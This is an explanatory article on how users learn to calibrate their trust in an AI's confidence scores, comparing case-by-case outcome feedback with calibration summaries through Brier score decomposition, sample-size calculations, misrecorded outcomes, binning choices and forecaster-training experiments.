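# Trial-by-trial and aggregate feedback on how far to trust an AI's confidence

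## What are the two kinds of feedback, and what is the user trying to learn?

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, which is the probability the system assigns to that answer being correct. For example, a system might assign 90% to a diagnosis of pneumonia from a scan. Users have to learn how far to trust these scores, because the scores are often systematically wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026) point out in *Learning to Trust* that neural networks and large language models are particularly prone to overconfidence. Users can learn from outcome feedback (also called trial-by-trial feedback), in which they find out after each case whether the answer was right, or from a calibration summary, a periodic report of how often answers were right at each level of confidence. Psychologists have studied both since the 1950s, mostly with people who were learning to judge their own probabilities.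 Experiments with AI users are much more recent.

Take a user who has seen 100 answers from one AI, 20 at each of five confidence levels from 50% to 90%. With outcome feedback, the record arrives as a stream. The first ten cases might run: 80%, right; 60%, wrong; 90%, right; 50%, right; 90%, wrong; 70%, right; 60%, right; 80%, right; 70%, wrong; 50%, wrong. Ninety more follow. With a calibration summary, the same 100 cases arrive as five rows and a total:

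| Confidence level | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The stream contains all the information in the table. A user could produce the same five rows on paper by sorting the cases by score and counting the correct ones. The stream also shows each case with its result, so the user may notice that the AI does badly on, say, night-time photographs. The table saves the user the sorting and counting, which few people can do in their heads for 100 cases.

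The two layouts are as old as the scoring of probability forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, listed ten rain forecasts one by one, each with its outcome, and then grouped a series of 85 into a table of five probability bands. In the top band, where the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

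### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines calibration over the long run. This makes sense because one wrong answer at 70% confidence is no sign of a fault, since three in ten such answers should be wrong. But if a judge gave 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 proved true, the judge would be badly calibrated. The basic difficulty with outcome feedback is that calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single outcome can reveal it.

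Lichtenstein and colleagues draw a calibration graph by collecting many scored answers, sorting them into bands by score, and plotting the share correct in each band against the band's average score. Scores run along the bottom and shares correct up the side. A perfectly calibrated source's points lie on the diagonal. All five points for the AI in the example lie below it, which means the AI is overconfident. The gap is 5 percentage points at the bottom of the range and 15 at the top, so the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident source's points lie above the diagonal, because more of its answers are right than its scores imply.

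Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier that identified cancerous white blood cells with 94% accuracy, but whose original probabilities were too cautious for that accuracy. The experimenters showed some participants those probabilities and others a recalibrated, more extreme version. The classifier was equally accurate in both cases, but only the recalibrated probabilities were well calibrated.

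Calibration is also separate from discrimination (many papers call it resolution), which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky: a doctor who always gives a 50% chance that a newborn will be a boy. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they are the same for boys and girls. Stone and Opel compare this doctor with a second one who is overconfident but does discriminate. Suppose, for illustration, that the second doctor's forecast is always either 100% or 0% and is right three times in four. A parent who knew this record could treat "certainly a boy" as a 75% chance of a boy and be better informed, whereas no such correction would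 make the first doctor's forecasts informative.

Brier's score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean of (*f* − *d*)² over all cases, where *f* is the stated probability and *d* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his original scale ran from 0 to 2. The usual version now counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1.

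The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In words, it is the variability of the events, plus the calibration error, minus the discrimination. In symbols, with *N* answers in all, *n*ₜ of them at confidence level *t*, a stated score *f*ₜ at that level, a share right *c*ₜ, and an overall share right *c̄*:

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (f_t - c_t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (c_t - \bar{c})^2$$

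The middle term, calibration error, is the average squared distance between the score and the share right at each level. The last term, discrimination, is the average squared distance between each level's share and the overall share, so it is large when the levels differ widely. Both doctors have a Brier score of 0.25. The first has variability of 0.25 and zero for the other two terms. The second has the same variability, plus calibration error and discrimination of 0.0625 each, which cancel. A single overall score would not distinguish a source that can be corrected from one that cannot.

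For the AI in the example, the variability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, the calibration error is 0.012 and the discrimination is 0.010, which gives a Brier score of 0.242. Showing "60%" beside every answer would give 0.240. This AI's scores do carry information, but taken at face value they are very slightly worse than no scores at all.

When a forecaster predicts rain, the variability term in the Brier score depends on the weather, which the forecaster can't control. An AI's confidence score predicts whether its own answer is right, so the term depends on how often the AI is right. It is 0.240 at 60% accuracy and about 0.056 at 94%. Brier scores from two AIs of unequal accuracy therefore don't compare the quality of their confidence scores alone. Stone and Opel give a related warning about discrimination. A doctor who puts the chance of a boy at either 75% or 25% discriminates between boys and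 girls, but if the forecasts are restated as confidence in the chosen answer, they all become 75% and the measured discrimination falls to zero. Likewise, an AI with a constant confidence score may give very good answers, but the score doesn't help in choosing among them.

### Four ways in which feedback can vary

Feedback can vary in at least four ways: when it arrives, how many cases it covers, whether it breaks the results down by confidence level, and whose accuracy it reports. "Trial-by-trial" and "aggregate" are therefore not two ends of a single scale.

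| Kind of feedback | Timing | Cases covered | Split by confidence level? | Whose accuracy, typically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Usually at once, sometimes late | One | No, though the user can see each score beside its result | The AI's, or the user's final decision |
| Overall accuracy summary | After a batch | Many | No | The AI's, the user's or the team's |
| Calibration summary | After a batch | Many | Yes | That of whoever gave the probabilities |
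| Combination | Some at once, some later | One and many | Sometimes | Often several at once |

Feedback can vary in when it arrives and in whether it covers single forecasts or summarizes many. In an experiment on forecasting share prices in Istanbul, *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995), all three groups got feedback once a week. One group got only the closing prices. For another, the experimenters also marked each price change next to the forecaster's own probabilities. The last group got all of this plus an overall score, a calibration score, and a comparison of average forecasts with actual frequencies for each range of price changes. So the outcome feedback came in weekly batches of 34 companies, on the same day as the summaries. An experiment that compares immediate outcomes with weekly summaries changes at least the timing and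 the level of detail, so either could explain a difference between its groups.

An overall accuracy summary is a single percentage. In the running example it would be 60%, and a user who remembered that the scores averaged 70% could subtract ten points from each. This crude correction gives 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, all within five points of the actual shares, so here the overall figure gives the user most of what the table would. It would not help with a different AI whose answers were right 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time at the same five levels. Average confidence and overall accuracy would then both be 70%, and the summary would not show that answers given at 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time.

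Summaries also differ in which part of the record they report. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal tested calibration feedback and resolution feedback separately and compared both with plain outcomes. Stone and Opel use "performance feedback" for any information about how accurate a person's judgements are in general, which includes calibration summaries. They use "environmental feedback" for lessons about the subject being judged, such as that a high fever goes with pneumonia, and they compared the two kinds in a study of students judging works of art. Environmental feedback doesn't measure anyone's accuracy, so it isn't in the table above, but it may help a user spot an AI's mistakes.

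Studies differ in whose accuracy the feedback reports. In the work on training forecasters, it is the forecaster's own. In AI experiments, it can be the AI's or the user's. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of an experiment with 240 people, participants saw an AI answer, chose whether to use it, and then saw whether the AI had been correct. Li and Steyvers asked people to judge whether the AI was right or wrong and told them whether that judgement was correct, which also told them whether the AI was right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked participants which of three cities a photograph showed and told them after each practice photograph whether their final decision was correct. Someone who rejected the AI's answer and was wrong would not learn from this whether the AI had been right, because the AI might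 have named either the correct city or the other wrong one.

That experiment also combined trial-by-trial and aggregate feedback. Before the practice photographs, participants read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then received a verdict on each decision and, at the end, saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. None of this was a calibration summary like the five-row table. Participants learned the direction of the AI's error, with an invented example of its size, and had to work out for themselves how far to trust a particular confidence score.

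### What the user can do with the answer

Brier could tell a forecaster to adjust the scale, but a user can't change the numbers an AI shows. The user can only reinterpret them, for example by reading "90%" as "about 75%", which is called mental recalibration. This can remove calibration error entirely, but it can't add discrimination, because all twenty answers at 90% get the same new number, including the five wrong ones. In the running example, perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score only from 0.242 to 0.230. To lower it further, the user has to know something about the individual case.

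The corrected reading may even be the reverse of the score. In one of Li and Steyvers' conditions, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. The AI was very poorly calibrated in that condition, but an ideal observer who had worked out the pattern could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, just as well as in the conditions where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right.

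Reading the AI's confidence more accurately helps only if it changes what the user does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, the behaviour of acting on the AI's answer, from trust, which is an attitude. Overreliance is following wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Some of each is unavoidable. A user who sensibly follows the AI when its stated confidence is 90% will still follow five wrong answers in twenty.

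Suppose each user is equally good at all 100 questions and follows the AI only when they think its answer is more likely to be right than their own. The table shows the expected number of right answers for three such users, assuming the shares in the running example are the AI's true rates.

| User's accuracy alone | Right without the AI | Right when reading scores at face value | Right when reading scores correctly |
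|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 61 | 61 |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| 75% | 75 | 73 | 75 |

The weakest user gains a lot from the AI but nothing from correcting its confidence scores, because the advice is to follow the AI at scores of 60% and above whether or not they are corrected. For the user who is right 70% of the time, the correction matters only when the AI reports 80% confidence, because it is then right 65% of the time, less often than the user. The strongest user does worse with the AI than without it if the scores are uncorrected, and correcting them removes this loss.

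Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the marginal value of an AI's signal as how much a person could reduce their expected loss by using the signal optimally, compared with making the best decision from their own information alone. That value is never negative, since the person can always ignore the signal. They then subtract a behavioural penalty for using the signal badly, and AI assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. For the 75% user in the table, if the only choice is whose answer to take, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is two answers in a hundred. Feedback about confidence scores can reduce the penalty but doesn't change the marginal value.

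To judge whether 65% is good enough, users also need some idea of how often they would be right themselves on cases of that kind, which a summary of the AI's record doesn't give them. Someone who knows exactly how reliable the AI is but overrates their own judgement will still reject answers they should have accepted.

There is evidence that people can learn that an AI's confidence scores are off without making better decisions. In the 2024 city experiment by Li and colleagues, 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI and got no feedback recognised its overconfidence, compared with 74% of those who got the combined feedback. Yet the AI's help raised accuracy by similar amounts in the two groups, 7.2 percentage points without feedback and 8.0 with it, a difference well within chance. Those who got feedback followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its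 right ones.

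## How many cases does it take to learn what a confidence level is worth?

In the running example, the AI got 15 of its 20 answers at 90% confidence right, which suggests reading "90%" as "about 75%". But 20 answers is a small sample, and an AI that is truly right nine times in ten would still have about a 4% chance of getting five or more wrong. To see how much a user can conclude from such a record, we can imagine an ideal statistician who remembers every case, counts without mistakes and draws only the conclusions that the evidence supports.

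### Sampling error at one confidence level

Suppose each answer at the 90% level is right with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. One answer is then like one toss of a biased coin. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. The average score is *p*, and its variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is *p*(1−*p*)² + (1−*p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1−*p*). Variances of independent cases add up, so the number right among *n* answers has variance *np*(1−*p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a share divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one:

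$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an AI is right 75% of the time at a given confidence level, the share it gets right in 20 cases has a standard error of 9.7 percentage points. About 95% of observed shares fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a record of 75% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 56% to 94%. Halving that range takes four times as many cases.

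The two-standard-errors rule is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models and found that the usual 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. After ten right answers out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the AI could never be wrong. Their recommended alternatives include a Bayesian update, which is also a natural model of someone learning case by case.

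The update starts with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of *p*. Beta(*a*, *b*) is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and its average is *a*/(*a*+*b*). A right answer multiplies the belief by *p*, which adds 1 to *a*, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 1−*p*, which adds 1 to *b*. The table shows the updates for two statisticians. One has no opinion at first and starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of *p* as equally likely. The other starts out trusting the score as if they had already seen about ten answers at that level, nine of them right. In the running example's stream, the first answer at 90% was right and the second was wrong. The last row assumes that the AI goes on being right three times in four.

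| Answers seen at 90% | Right | Belief, starting with no opinion | Estimate | Belief, starting with trust in the score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | Beta(9, 1) | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 67% | Beta(10, 1) | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 50% | Beta(10, 2) | 83% |
| 20 | 15 | Beta(16, 6) | 73% | Beta(24, 6) | 80% |
| 100 | 75 | Beta(76, 26) | 75% | Beta(84, 26) | 76% |

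After 20 cases, the statistician with no initial opinion puts *p* between 53% and 89% with 95% probability, and gives a 1.4% chance that it is 90% or more. After 100 cases, the range is 66% to 82%. The estimates from the two starting points differ by about seven percentage points after 20 cases and about two after 100 (74.5% and 76.4% before rounding). Starting with an opinion can narrow the range, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to choose a good initial opinion is usually missing or unreliable.

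### Telling 75% from 90%

The number of cases needed to tell whether an AI's "90%" really means 75% depends on how often the statistician is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the test should wrongly find overconfidence at most 5% of the time, and if the true rate is 75%, it should detect the overconfidence at least 80% of the time.

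The test sets a cutoff and declares the AI overconfident if the observed share falls below it. To keep false alarms to 5%, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard errors below 90%. To catch a true 75% four times in five, it has to be 0.842 standard errors above 75%. Both conditions hold at once when

$$n = \left(\frac{0.842\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}}{0.90-0.75}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.3644+0.4935}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 32.7$$

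*The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, gives this standard formula. Rounding up gives 33 cases. With 33 cases, the standard error is 5.2 points if the true rate is 90% and 7.5 points if it is 75%. The first condition then puts the cutoff at 90 − 1.645 × 5.2 = 81.4%, and the second puts it at nearly the same place, 75 + 0.842 × 7.5 = 81.3%, which confirms the result. If one answer in five comes with 90% confidence, the user needs about 165 cases to collect 33 at that level.

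The formula assumes the share can take any value, but counts are whole numbers. An exact calculation gives a power of only 75% at 33 cases. Power first reaches 80% at 40 cases, dips below it at 42 and 43, and stays above it from 44. SAS describes the same sawtooth pattern in an example about late flights, where the formula gives 119 flights but the exact test's power isn't reliably above 80% until 130. So 33 is slightly too low, and 40 to 44 (or 200 to 220 cases overall) is safer.

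The size of the error matters far more than these refinements. The next table applies the formula to other true rates. Its last column shows the effect of mistakes in the records, which is discussed later.

| True share right at "90%" | Cases needed at that level | Cases overall, if one in five is at that level | Cases needed at that level if 10% of outcomes are misrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 50 | 20 |
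| 70% | 20 | 100 | 42 |
| 75% | 33 | 165 | 72 |
| 80% | 69 | 345 | 157 |
| 85% | 253 | 1,265 | 601 |

Gross overconfidence shows up within a few dozen cases, but detecting a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy takes over a thousand. Small errors usually matter less, though. A user who is right 75% of the time alone loses little by not knowing whether the AI is right 74% or 77% of the time at a given confidence level, because following the AI's answer or their own gives nearly the same result.

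These numbers are for one confidence level, chosen in advance. A user who ran the same test on all five levels of a perfectly calibrated AI would have up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. People also tend to overreact to chance, which would add to the false alarms.

Medical statisticians face this problem when they test models that predict patients' outcomes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, assuming its predictions were perfectly calibrated. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the actual risk estimated from the studies' calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. Under the field's rules of thumb, such a curve needs at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not. Getting 200 wrong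 answers takes about 500 cases for an AI that is right 60% of the time, and more than 3,300 for one that is right 94% of the time. Riley and colleagues think these rules are too crude, because the number needed also depends on how the predictions are spread, and they prefer a calculation for each model. Either way, a calibration summary based on 100 cases is a rough guide.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

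So far the user has learned truthfully whether each answer was right. In practice the record may contain mistakes: a pathologist misreads a slide, or a customer marks a correct answer as unhelpful. Suppose the AI's true accuracy at some level is *a*, and the record shows the opposite of the truth in a share *e* of cases. Then the answers recorded as right consist of right answers recorded correctly, *a*(1−*e*), and wrong answers recorded as right, (1−*a*)*e*. Together they make

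$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a(1-2e)+e$$

If 10% of outcomes are misrecorded, a true 90% appears as 82% and a true 75% as 70%. The gap that the statistician has to detect shrinks from 15 points to 12, and both rates move closer to 50%, where chance variation is largest. Putting 82% and 70% into the sample-size formula gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.842\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}+1.645\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18}}{0.12}\right)^2 \approx 71.9$$

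or 72 cases, which means about 360 overall. One mistake in ten more than doubles the need.

That calculation assumes that the statistician knows about the mistakes and compares the record with 82%. Someone who doesn't know will compare it with 90% and conclude that a perfectly calibrated AI is overconfident. Across the five levels from 50% to 90%, such an AI would appear to be right 50%, 58%, 66%, 74% and 82% of the time, a flattened line much like the one in the running example. Seeing more cases would only make that person more certain of the wrong conclusion. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) proves this for a wider class of recording errors and adds that a majority vote among several fallible judges doesn't in general remove the bias. In some of the paper's experiments, adjusting a model to fit the faulty labels made its true calibration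 worse.

If the error rate *e* is known, subtracting it from the observed accuracy and dividing by 1−2*e* corrects for the errors. With *e* at 10%, an observed accuracy of 82% becomes (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 90%. Epidemiologists have long used a more general version, which allows different error rates for missed cases and false alarms. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction also magnifies the sampling error. For 20 cases, a true rate of 75% and the same *e*, dividing by 0.8 gives a standard error of about 12.8 points, compared with 9.7 for perfect records. If half the outcomes are recorded wrongly, the divisor is zero and the record contains no information.

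The error rate is often only a rough estimate. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and correcting for the test's errors cut the estimate to 2.4%. But the study that supplied the test's false-positive rate had included only 32 women without HIV, and the corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that correcting a level's accuracy takes only the average error rate at that level, which is much easier to find than which particular outcomes are wrong. One way to find it is to have several people judge the same cases. Hanada and Futami show that three informative judges are enough, or two if the cases also fall into high-score and low-score groups with different true rates. Both results require the judges to make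 mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all find the same cases hard.

### Why the counts can be enough

The calculations above use only the number of answers at each level and the number that were right, not the order of the results. If the AI is right with probability *p* each time, a particular sequence of 15 right and 5 wrong answers has probability *p*¹⁵(1−*p*)⁵, and this is the same for all 15,504 possible orders. So once the counts are known, every order is equally likely whatever *p* is, and the order can't be evidence about *p*. Statisticians call such counts a sufficient statistic.

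The same holds for all five levels together. The probability of the whole stream is the product of one such term for each level, so the ten counts in the table determine what anyone can infer about calibration. This fits how meteorologists think about forecasts. In *A general framework for forecast verification*, Murphy and Winkler (1987) based the assessment of forecasts on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, or how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. A calibration summary estimates this joint distribution.

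If the AI is stable and the cases at a given confidence level are interchangeable, an ideal statistician would learn the same thing about the AI's calibration from watching 100 outcomes as from reading the five-row table. If real users learn more from one format, there must be another reason. They may forget or miscount cases, or skim a table that they would have absorbed case by case. Trial-by-trial feedback also includes details of each case that the table omits, and it arrives earlier, so a user can start correcting after 30 cases instead of waiting for the summary at 100.

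### When the counts are not enough

Suppose the developer updates the AI halfway through. Of the answers given with 90% confidence, 18 of 20 were right before the update and 12 of 20 after it. A summary of the whole period would show 30 of 40, or 75%, which matches neither version's accuracy. Only someone who gets feedback on each answer could see the drop, and at about 2.3 standard errors it could still just possibly be chance. Separate summaries for each version would solve this if the user knows when the AI changed and can wait for enough new cases.

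Each case also provides less evidence when errors come in clusters. Suppose the 20 answers concern four documents, five questions each, and the AI either understands a document and answers everything right or misunderstands it and gets everything wrong. Then there are only four independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error at 75% is 22 percentage points instead of 10. Real clustering is usually milder. If the correlation between two answers about the same document is 0.25, the variance doubles, and the number of cases needed rises from 33 to 66. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that, among the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters gave ranges of the right width at every sample size.

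Errors can also cluster by type of case. Suppose that 15 of the 20 photographs at the 90% level were taken by day and 5 at night, and that the AI got 12 of the daytime ones right but only 3 of the night-time ones. The table correctly shows 75% accuracy, but the best reading of "90%" would be about 80% for a daytime photograph and 60% for a night-time one. A user could notice this difference in the stream, but five night-time photographs are far too few to establish it, since the standard error is 22 percentage points. A user who tries enough ways of dividing the cases will also find spurious patterns.

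*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares how many cases it takes to build predictions that are calibrated on average with how many it takes to make them calibrated within each of many groups. The number of cases needed to bring the error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε² for overall calibration and roughly as 1/ε³ for calibration within every group. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many cases in the first setting and about eight times as many in the second. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the number of groups grows as the target error shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at 1/ε², though each small group still needs enough cases of its own.

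### Few wide levels or many thin ones

The running example's AI gives only five different scores, but many systems can report any percentage, so someone has to decide how to group the scores into bands. If 100 answers fall on 50 different scores, two on each, the standard error at a typical score is about 31 points, which is too large for the table to be useful. Putting all the answers in one band reduces the standard error to 5 points but shows only the overall accuracy. Wide bands can also hide errors that cancel out. If the AI is underconfident at 82% and overconfident at 88%, a band from 80% to 90% may look perfectly calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) shows that a test with fixed bands fails to detect miscalibration narrower than a band, however many cases it has, so the number of bands should grow with the data.

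Hanada and Futami show how fast the number of confidence bands can grow with the number of cases. With *M* equal bands and *n* cases, the error from lumping different scores together shrinks in proportion to 1/*M*, while the error from chance grows in proportion to √(*M*/*n*). The two balance when *M* is proportional to the cube root of *n*, so if five bands suit 100 cases, ten suit 800. The formula doesn't give the starting number, which depends on how sharply the AI's calibration changes from one score to the next.

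A calibration graph also depends on exactly where the bands begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, looked at 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Splitting the scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal bands produced drastically different graphs from the same forecasts, and with ten bands a sharp spike appeared near 25%, where there was little data. A review by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, quoted in a later paper, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), warns that the choice of bands "enables the analyst to fudge results". People who design calibration summaries for users can also choose the bands.

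Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the confidence bands, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If the AI were right 13 times in 20 at 70% confidence but only 11 times in 20 at 80%, their method would merge the two levels and report 24 out of 40, or 60%, for both. For one set of rain forecasts from Niamey, it merged all forecasts from about 40% to 81% into a single band, in which it had rained 48% of the time. The assumption is usually sensible, but it would be wrong for an AI that is less accurate when it is more confident, like the AI in one condition of Li and Steyvers' experiment.

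Levels can share more evidence if the statistician assumes that the AI's errors follow a smooth curve. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use a curve with two parameters. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$\log\frac{\text{true rate}}{1-\text{true rate}} = \log\delta + \gamma \log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

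Here δ shifts all the readings up or down, and γ stretches or compresses them. A calibrated AI has both equal to 1. For the running example, the best fit is δ ≈ 0.89 and γ ≈ 0.56, which turns the scores 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% into 47%, 53%, 59%, 66% and 75%. These estimates are close to the observed shares but more certain, because all 100 cases are used to estimate the same two parameters. At the 70% level, which has neighbours on both sides, the standard error falls from 11 points to 5. At the 90% level it falls from about 10 points to 8, as if the user had seen 30 cases there instead of 20. At that ratio, the worked example would need about 110 cases instead of 165.

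Guthrie and Franck also calculate the probability that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, given the record. In the running example, starting from even odds, their method gives a 72% probability after 100 cases that the AI is calibrated, although a conventional test of the same curve would reject calibration at the 5% level. The results differ because the Bayesian method assigns half of the prior probability to exact calibration and penalises the more flexible curve for its two extra parameters. If the next 100 cases repeated the same record, the probability would drop to 11%. People could therefore reasonably disagree after 100 cases about whether this AI is overconfident at all, but there would be much less room for disagreement after 200. According to *BRcal* (2024), which describes software for the method, the calculation behaves sensibly with samples as small as 30, but with so few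 cases the result is often inconclusive.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) combines a curve and a table by fitting a smooth curve, then grouping its output into bands. In image recognition tests with 1,000 cases, this gave a lower calibration error than counting within bands alone, especially when there were many bands. A designer could use the same approach to offer a finer summary without making users wait for more data.

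Sharing evidence across levels also helps explain how people can learn from short streams. Li and Steyvers' participants improved within 50 cases spread over 11 possible scores, an average of fewer than five cases per score, and they appear to have used a curve of this kind. Their task was also easy, since the AI's right and wrong answers came with very different scores. Someone who relies on a curve will miss any error that doesn't fit its shape. In an example from *T-Cal*, a model's scores are alternately too high and too low along the scale, and a test based on a curve's slope and intercept doesn't detect this even as cases accumulate.

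## What did training forecasters show about the two kinds of feedback?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to teach people to put better probabilities on their own answers and forecasts. Summaries of people's calibration usually helped, while feedback on individual outcomes had mixed and often negligible effects. An ideal statistician would learn as much about calibration from watching 100 outcomes as from reading a five-row table of them, but ordinary people apparently don't. The people in these studies were judging their own answers and forecasts, not a machine's, so the results apply only partly to AI users.

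### Training with calibration summaries alone

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports perhaps the most intensive of these experiments. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. For each question, they chose between two possible answers and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly. After each session, they received a personal calibration graph, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with the experimenters. They never received the correct answer to any question, so the experiment tested the calibration summary without outcome feedback.

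Participants improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran a second experiment with only three sessions and saw the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of all participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

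The fast learning may be partly due to the size of the first summary, which covered 200 answers. If those were spread evenly over the six round levels from 50% to 100%, each level would have about 33, roughly the number needed to tell a true accuracy of 75% from one of 90%. People don't spread their answers evenly, but a large bias would still have been visible in the first summary.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested 15 of their trainees again three months to a year later for *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). The trainees answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. So did 12 untrained people and eight "experts" who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

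| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus share right | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given at 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The typical gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, measured as the square root of the calibration error, was 11 percentage points for the untrained group, 7 for the trained group and 10 for the experts. Even a perfectly calibrated person would have a gap of about 4 points by chance on a test of this length. The experts were so determined not to be overconfident that they ended up underconfident.

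The last row of the table makes the trainees' result less impressive. It shows how much average confidence rose from the harder half of the test to the easier half, divided by how much the share of correct answers rose. A value of 1 would mean that confidence rose as much as accuracy. The trainees were no better than untrained people at matching their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. When confidence responds so weakly to difficulty, people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors cancel at some intermediate difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this happens at about 78% right for the untrained group and 63% for the trained one. The trainees got 67% right on the follow-up, the same as in their last round of training, so their result may have been due to luck in the difficulty of the test. In that case, they had learned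 a lower general level of confidence that suited questions of a certain difficulty.

### Summaries compared with outcomes

Benson and Önkal's 1992 experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. Participants made 55 probability forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before the second, third and fourth. One group got simple outcome feedback. The other groups got calibration feedback, resolution feedback (on how well their forecasts discriminated) or covariance feedback, which splits up the Brier score in another way.

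Outcome feedback had very little effect, even though the forecasters who received it had the results of 165 football forecasts by the last session. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced overforecasting, the habit of setting probabilities too high. Resolution and covariance feedback had little more effect than outcome feedback. Forecasters can't learn how to do better from a resolution score because it contains no information about football.

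The gain from calibration feedback again came in one step, but this time between the second and third sessions, so forecasters needed two summaries instead of one. Sample size could explain this too. If 55 forecasts are spread evenly over the eleven round probabilities from 0% to 100%, there are only five at each, and the standard error at 80% is 18 percentage points. Many forecasters also began with two-digit probabilities such as 73%, which made the groups even smaller. All the groups that got performance feedback switched to round numbers, and those with calibration or resolution feedback also used fewer different numbers, which would have made their next summary easier to learn from. It's also possible that people needed a round to understand the graph.

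The experiment shows that people learn more from sorted results than from unsorted ones. All the groups got their feedback in batches between sessions, so the experiment did not test whether showing people the outcome straight after each forecast would have worked better.

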